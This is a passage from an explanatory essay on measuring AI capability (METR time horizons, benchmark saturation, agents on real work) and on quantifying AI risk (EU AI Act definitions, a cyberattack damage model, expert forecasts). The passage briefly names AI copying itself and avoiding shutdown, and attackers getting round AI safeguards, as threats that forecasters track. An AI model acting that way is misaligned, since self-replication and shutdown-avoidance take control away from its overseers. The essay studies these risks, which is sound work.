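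The improvement didn't last. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours.

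Ordinary benchmarks can become *saturated*, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. In MMLU, for example, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Lee notes that the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), by Akhtar and colleagues, examined 60 language-model benchmarks that major developers had used in their technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test questions private didn't seem to help, but benchmarks compiled by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones.

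Two saturated benchmarks may rank the top five models differently only because they can no longer distinguish between models that good, so the disagreement doesn't show that the models have different strengths.

METR responded to this problem with a larger update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research. They report that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes new tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than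 at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kinniment and colleagues published robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons alongside these results. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially once benchmarks include longer tasks.

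Longer tasks are also expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to make one. People may also disagree about whether someone has done an open-ended task well. If an evaluator collects more opinions, they may settle on an average of several standards instead of on one standard.

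### Two methods with the same trend

The ECI and METR's time horizon rate difficulty from different data, so agreement between them should count for more than repeating either one. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb, which others had already noticed, that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

The two growth rates are also roughly consistent. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives Epoch AI's estimate of progress since late 2024 as 14 points a year. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double about every 130 days. That is almost exactly METR's figure of 131 days since 2023, although METR's figure since 2024 is only 89. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, which implies a doubling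 every 111 days. These figures are not fully independent confirmations, because the five-point rule of thumb comes from models in METR's own sample and OpenAI used a version of Epoch's method.

Both measures also sped up in about 2024, which many people took as evidence that AI progress had really accelerated. Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have caused both accelerations.

About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short and involve a single step, while most of the others take many steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will do so about 60% of the time. The same improvement therefore raises the score by 5 points on single-step tasks and 25 points on ten-step tasks. A model that improved steadily would seem to speed up once it had passed most of the single-step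 tasks, and METR's raw scores do start rising faster once they reach about 25%.

The benchmarks in the ECI changed at around the same time. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and Lewis calculates that they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks. Developers were also releasing their first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The index may have accelerated partly because its tests had moved towards what these models did best. If so, the two measures agree partly because both emphasise the same skills, and their agreement is weaker evidence about capability as a whole.

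Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. As Lewis would expect, WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, doesn't show the acceleration. But reasoning models may have been a real advance that happened to help less with WeirdML. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could run models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks with the same mix of skills at every level of difficulty.

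METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine existing benchmarks. Progress wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any domain, but the horizons differed widely, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So the methods agree much better on how fast horizons grow than on how long they are. Even the agreement on growth is somewhat uncertain, because many of these horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

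### Giving every model the same preparation

Moritz Hardt and colleagues have studied why benchmarks meant to test similar skills often rank models differently. One reason is that the models have had different amounts of training on the kinds of questions in each benchmark. A developer may have trained one model on thousands of questions in a benchmark's style, while another model first encounters that style in the test.

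In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Before testing on each benchmark, they gave every model the same extra training on material from that benchmark. The rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks, and a single dimension accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores.

This is good evidence for the realist, because the disagreement shrank after the researchers removed a plausible source of bias. If the benchmarks had been measuring unrelated abilities, it is not obvious why equal preparation would have made the rankings more similar.

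But a score after preparation measures something different from a score without it. It shows how well a model can do with practice, which matters to a company that intends to retrain the model for its own work. Someone who will use the model as released should care more about the unprepared score, even though it agrees less well with other tests. The method also requires retraining the model, which outsiders can't easily do with the closed models that lead most rankings.

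### Comparing benchmarks with real work

Benchmarks and real work differ enough that agreement between them would be impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents working on their own succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

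The success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A change in the mix of requests could therefore move the overall rate even if the agents stayed the same. According to iXBT, OpenAI acknowledges this, since its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

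Naam used these data to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, after raising OpenAI's figures to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, showing an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes. The horizons inferred from ECI scores are roughly 9 hours, or 33 times the OpenAI estimate, and 6 hours, or 41 times the Google figure.

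Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, but this conclusion depends a great deal on the choice of 80%. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows why. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges of task length are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.62 at the longer one, a fall of 0.46 per doubling. Extending that line, and doing the same for March, gives these horizons:

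| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but at 80% it hardly changed. A line through two points is weak evidence for any estimate, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the task lengths in the data. Still, the same records can support the conclusion that progress at work is fast or that it is slow, depending on how reliable an agent has to be. One possible reason for the difference is that agents still fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions.

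The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Half of the projects had taken the professionals more than about 11.5 hours. On a typical METR curve, a model with GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would pass about 27% of software tasks that long, but the best agent initially succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Many of the projects involved design, video or other work that METR doesn't test. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, so benchmarks that made AI look useful for long projects were badly misleading in 2025 and are less so now.

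In the same month, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the ECI, but when Epoch's staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A test with short, checkable answers could easily miss these weaknesses.

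Two studies of AI research also found less ability than the time horizons would suggest. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but some of the failures were obvious, such as ignoring a length limit.

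The other study, by METR, measures an AI agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed in this contest. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although its time horizon is more than two hours. The contest had already been through dozens of rounds of improvement, so the agents had to find ideas that experts had missed.

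### What counts as a task, and whose time

These measurements use the words "task" and "success" in quite different ways:

| Measurement | What counts as a task | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A self-contained job with a clear test of success | Skilled people who are new to the project |
| OpenAI's internal rates | A researcher's request whose outcome is known | An estimate of how long a person would take |
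| Remote Labor Index | A real, paid freelance project | The professional who did the project |
| Epoch AI's test | A piece of Epoch's own work | The standard Epoch expects of its staff |

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

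OpenAI described its method in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If uncertain outcomes are more common for difficult work, the published success rates are too high. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention, so the September success rates aren't directly comparable with the November rates for agents working on their own.

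### Sampling error, bias and different measurands

Some of the disagreement is sampling error. This error shrank for models with horizons of a few hours when METR added tasks, and grew again when Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Adding more long tasks should reduce it again, at least until newer models pass those too.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the trend less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for METR often having only a few human attempts at a task. This widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

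Bias is harder to rule out. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited many of its testers through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. They also got bonuses for finishing quickly, so it isn't clear which incentive was stronger. If everyone worked at half speed, all the horizons would double and the trend would stay the same. The trend would change only if the bias differed between long and short tasks, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

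Witkin also complains that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest collection have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Evaluators can reduce this bias by writing new tasks, just as Hardt and colleagues reduced the bias from unequal practice. Differences between testing programs have also shrunk. When METR ran its old tasks on two testing programs, the horizon for o3 was 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other. On the new tasks, it was 116 and 119 minutes.

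The gap between benchmarks and real work has been harder to resolve, and part of it comes from how human time is defined. On METR's own code, insiders were about ten times as fast as newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would take, and the same ratio applies to them, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer 160, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about 3.3. If the estimates already describe a newcomer's time, the gap stays at 33. OpenAI defines the figure as the time "a human" would take, which could mean either, and recording more tasks wouldn't show which is right.

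## Whether the risk from an AI system is a quantity

Two people can agree on what an AI system can do and still disagree about how dangerous it is. A model that finds security flaws endangers a hospital only if someone who wants to attack the hospital has access to the model and uses it to find a flaw that the staff haven't fixed. The harm then depends on how many patients need the hospital's computers that day, and on how people weigh a delayed operation against a stolen medical record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output.

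Risk can therefore change while the model stays the same. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period:

R = Σ p(ω) L(ω).

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability, and L(ω) is the size of the loss it would cause. The probabilities depend on where and how people use the system, so Banerjee and Raju conclude that risk isn't a property of a model alone. The losses depend on what people value.

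*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers only the probability and severity of harm. The chance that a company's new chatbot sells unexpectedly well is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51.

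### The EU's definition

The EU AI Act regulates riskier AI systems more strictly. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and it covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things.

A probability is always the probability of some event, but people often leave the event vague. A forecaster's "40% chance of rain" may mean that it rains at some point on 40% of days like this one, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

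The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a chatbot causes one harm per ten million interactions. Someone who uses it ten times a day has 3,650 interactions a year, so their chance of coming to harm in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^3,650 ≈ 0.000365,

or about 0.04%. If the whole service handles a billion interactions a day, it causes about 100 harms daily. The probability of harm is therefore 0.00001% per interaction, 0.04% per user per year, and practically 100% per day for the service. A company could call this risk tiny and a regulator could call it a certainty, and both would be right. This is definitional uncertainty, and naming the event removes it.

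But converting one of these figures into another requires knowing how the harms cluster. Suppose all the harm comes instead from faulty updates that happen about once every ten years and each harm 365,000 people. The average is still one harm per ten million interactions, but the chance that the service harms anyone tomorrow drops from near certainty to about 1 in 3,650.

People who agree on the event may still estimate its probability differently if it has never happened. For the chatbot that gave no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, the observed frequency is zero. A Bayesian (someone who updates a prior belief on evidence) who began by treating all rates as equally likely would estimate 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. A cautious regulator might use 0.3%, roughly the highest rate that the test can't confidently rule out. Gasiola and colleagues recommend reporting estimates under several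 interpretations. In this case, more testing would also bring the three estimates closer together.

Measuring severity requires a unit, and money is the obvious one, but the European Commission said when it assessed the planned Act that it couldn't put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. An EU court has since ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad, though few people would treat that sum as the value of privacy in general.

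Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead, as courts do when they decide which of two rights matters more in a case. Rankings are easier to agree on, but multiplying them by probabilities gives arbitrary results. Suppose system A has a 10% chance of causing moderate harm and system B has a 4% chance of causing severe harm. If moderate harm counts as 2 and severe harm as 4, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.16. If severe harm counts as 10 instead, A still scores 0.20 but B scores 0.40. Both scales rank the harms in the same order, but A is riskier on the first scale and B is riskier on the second.

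Even when the probability of a harm and its damage in euros are known exactly, regulators can combine them in more than one way. A 1-in-1,000 chance of €1 billion in damage and a 50% chance of €2 million both have an expected cost of €1 million. A regulator who starts by excluding systems that couldn't cause €100 million in damage would examine only the first risk, while one who starts by excluding harms with a probability below 1% would examine only the second.

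Gasiola and colleagues think the Act puts the severity of harm ahead of its likelihood. It bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however likely harm is in each case. They also think it weighs harms against benefits, since it bans emotion recognition in workplaces but allows it for medical or security purposes. On this reading, two systems with the same expected harm can belong in different legal categories, so the category partly reflects a decision about what is worth tolerating.

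### Whether there is a right probability

A legislator can choose the event and the unit for measuring its severity, but choosing a probability for convenience would defeat the purpose of estimating it. Whether a correct probability exists depends on what probabilities are.

Some people think of probabilities as facts about the world. For common harms, the probability can be a frequency, such as the share of a chatbot's medical answers that contain a dangerous dose. For events that happen once or never, it can be a propensity, which is a situation's tendency to produce the event. A radium atom, for example, has a definite chance of decaying within a year whether or not anyone has measured it.

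It is less clear that an AI disaster next year has a definite chance in this sense. Nobody can rerun the year a thousand times, and a frequency taken from past cases depends on which cases one counts as similar. One could estimate the chance that a new model contributes to a major cyberattack from the record of all models, of models from the same company, or of models with similar scores on cyber tests. These records could give quite different frequencies, and a model more capable than any before it may have no close precedents.

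Others think that a probability is a rational degree of belief. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that risk scientists often recommend such subjective probabilities for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. A degree of belief can be a range instead of a single number. In their example, an evaluator puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%. The evaluator therefore considers this at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips, and no more likely than heads in one.

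An interval can be precise enough for a decision. If a harm has a probability between 25% and 50% and would cost $1 million, the expected loss is between $250,000 and $500,000. A safeguard that prevents the harm is worth buying at $200,000 and not at $600,000, but at $300,000 the interval doesn't determine whether to buy it. However, an evaluator who can't justify a probability of exactly 40% may not be able to justify endpoints of exactly 25% and 50% either.

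Wilson and colleagues adopt a view from risk science that combines parts of both positions. Risk exists objectively, because AI systems are unpredictable no matter who assesses them, but any description of the risk is "inter-subjective at best", meaning it depends on judgements that assessors can share. This is plausible, but a realist about risk needs more, because the future may be objectively uncertain without there being an objective number for how uncertain it is.

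A third group thinks that some AI risks can't be given probabilities at all. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risks with known probabilities and *uncertainty*, where people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them, as with a die loaded in an unknown way. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that advanced AI is worse than this, because nobody can list all the possible events.

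It is hard to imagine what evidence would favour a probability of 5% over 1% or 20% for "a disaster nobody has thought of". Adding this event to the list at 5% could make the probabilities add up to 100%, but calculating the expected loss would also require knowing how bad the disaster would be.

Carpenter and colleagues still propose estimating the risk. One group would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate group with experience in insurance would estimate each story's probability and cost. The groups would repeat this many times to imagine more of the possible disasters. This would counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen.

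If the stories didn't overlap and every estimate were right, the sum of the estimates would be a lower bound on the risk. Each new story would raise the sum even if the world hadn't become more dangerous, and nobody could tell how much further it had to rise.

### A quantitative model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on an AI risk. They modelled nine kinds of attack, chosen by attacker, target and method. These are phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the yearly damage:

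damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the damage would be about $101 million, because the increases multiply.

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of success at each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from a standard list of 14 hacking tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step. An attack with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raised the chance at each step to 90%, the attack would succeed 59% of the time.

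They estimated the damage at three levels of AI capability. The baseline, which assumes attackers get no useful help from AI, comes from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. The "state of the art" level represents the best AI in October 2025, so it is out of date. The "saturated" level represents AI that can do every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

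No data connect solving these tasks with real attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the connection for ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each of five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasons online and estimated again.

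Repeating this for the other eight kinds of attack would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers turned each set of estimates into a probability distribution and combined the distributions by *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The results of many runs show both the average damage and how uncertain it is.

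AI at the October 2025 level increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. Saturated AI increased it further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so AI seemed to increase both the number and the quality of attacks.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the expected damage fell. Claude's simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For factors such as the number of attackers, the mean of the distribution is

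(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the baseline runs from 100 to 900 attackers with 200 as the most likely number, the mean is 300. If an estimator keeps 200 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 150 to 250, the mean falls to 200 and expected damage drops by a third. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in roughly this way.

Human and simulated experts also disagreed about the one scenario that both groups estimated. Their probabilities were within about 6 percentage points of each other on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. If three factors were each 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 as large. In the actual results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

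The spread of the estimates grew with capability in almost every scenario. Some of this growth is arithmetic, because doubling every possible value also doubles the gap between the highest and lowest. But among the human experts, extreme outcomes became more prominent even after the researchers adjusted for the overall scale. The experts were, reasonably, less sure about AI that didn't exist yet. The simulated experts showed no clear pattern after the same adjustment.

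Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards, and they don't model how defenders might respond. Some of the uncertainty came from the experts' mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Better procedures could correct errors like these, so not all of the spread in the estimates is evidence that the risk lacks a definite value.

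### How far forecasters disagree

Researchers have also asked people directly for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a survey in May and June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median answers from AI experts:

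| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI remains a capable assistant if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The typical expert's answers for the period up to 2100 therefore differ by a factor of five, depending on how capable AI becomes.

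Medians hide considerable disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed earlier forecasts from the same project on a wide range of questions about AI. About half of the variation came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher estimates from 272 experts, who revised them over three rounds. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if current practices continue.

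The definitions explain much of the contrast. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, while the 272 experts counted outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. But the definitions may not explain all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, but at most about a 25% chance by 2031. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the 18 risks aren't independent, and some, such as unemployment, could cause huge losses without any single event. So the two groups may disagree about the future, or may have answered different questions.

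### Whether discussion brought them closer

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, discussed such questions for months. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The groups' estimates converged little.

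A smaller project in 2023 tried harder to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI worked for eight weeks with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard.

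The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also nearly agreed on the chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, which the sceptics put at 90% and the worried group at 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

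They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

Past accuracy hasn't settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the questions asked in 2022 that had answers by mid-2025, and found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate.

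### Whether disagreement shows that there is no right answer

People often disagree about things that have definite answers. Scientists disagreed about whether molecules existed, even though a glass of water contained a definite number of them all along. So there may be a right probability even when informed people discuss it for weeks and still differ by a factor of more than 100.

The argument is stronger when people disagree about what their words mean. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed public debates about AI and found that disputes over existential risk are mostly about causes and predictions rather than which outcomes are desirable. Disputes over AI companions are more often about values and definitions, including what a good human connection is. Extinction is a fairly clear event, and if anyone is alive in 2101, it will not have happened by then.

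Still, a definite outcome doesn't guarantee a definite probability beforehand. If probabilities are degrees of belief, two reasonable people may start with different probabilities, and evidence may not bring them to agree in time. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) and a worried person puts it at 25% (odds of 1 to 3). Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the sceptic to about 1% and the worried person to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

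To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence that is 333 times as likely if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't. For common events, such evidence accumulates, and people with different initial estimates usually end up close together. An existential catastrophe can't be observed repeatedly, so forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence.

The definition of the event also affects how much people disagree. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

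### When an estimate changes the risk

Publishing a risk estimate can change the risk by prompting people to act. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Forecasting the harm therefore requires forecasting such responses, which the published forecast may itself influence.

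Suppose a disaster has an 8% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it acts, and the government acts whenever the official estimate is 5% or higher. The true chance is then 2% if the estimate is at least 5% and 8% if the estimate is lower, so no single official estimate can be right.

If the response is gradual, an accurate estimate may exist. Suppose the risk is 10% minus half of the figure the government publishes. An estimate of about 6.7% would then be correct, because 10 − 6.7 / 2 ≈ 6.7.

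Forecasters can also avoid the problem by giving one estimate for each possible response. In the example, "8% without action and 2% with it" is true whatever the government does. The study of 272 experts took this approach. The number of risks estimated to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5 with practical safety measures in place.

### What insurers and nuclear engineers have

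Insurers and nuclear engineers routinely quantify the risk of rare disasters, so a lack of precedent doesn't by itself make a risk impossible to quantify. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures that have happened. If two cooling pumps each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

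That calculation requires records of how often pumps fail and knowledge of how the pumps affect each other. If the second pump fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, perhaps because one flood can disable both, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000, ten times higher. Engineers can look for such connections because they have the plant's design. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable design, because training produces a model's internal workings without anyone planning them piece by piece.

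The cyberattack model breaks a disaster down in the same way, but the data on the parts are much poorer. Criminals rarely publish their failed attacks, and victims may hide the successful ones or never notice them. Attackers also change their methods, whereas a pump doesn't adapt when an engineer fixes a fault. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them.

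Insurers have estimated their losses from at least one kind of attack without precedent, when a US government programme asked them to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium-137 over central Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues use this exercise as a model for AI, but the government specified the bomb, the street corner and the wind, and asked mainly about the cost. The insurers already knew which buildings and workers they covered. They didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, which is usually the harder part for an AI catastrophe.

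Some of the missing data may come with time. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the standard terms, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make it possible to count harms from drugs. Doctors can now identify liver damage from a new drug and compare its frequency with that of other drugs. AI harms could also become countable if people agreed on what to record, though this would help much more with frequent harms than with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

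Some losses from cybercrime are already counted. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert predicted $46 billion for 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts once the FBI publishes its total for 2031, but the total will leave out unreported losses and won't show how much of the damage was due to AI.

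## What follows when a safety rule depends on an imprecise number

A company either adopts a safeguard or doesn't, even if the number behind the decision could be anything from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about which safeguards it will use as its models become more dangerous.

The policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research has two conditions, which Ajeya Cotra summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic has to observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It also has to be plausible that AI's work on that research, rather than extra computing power or some other input, explains the speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that by this point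 Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the automated research section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

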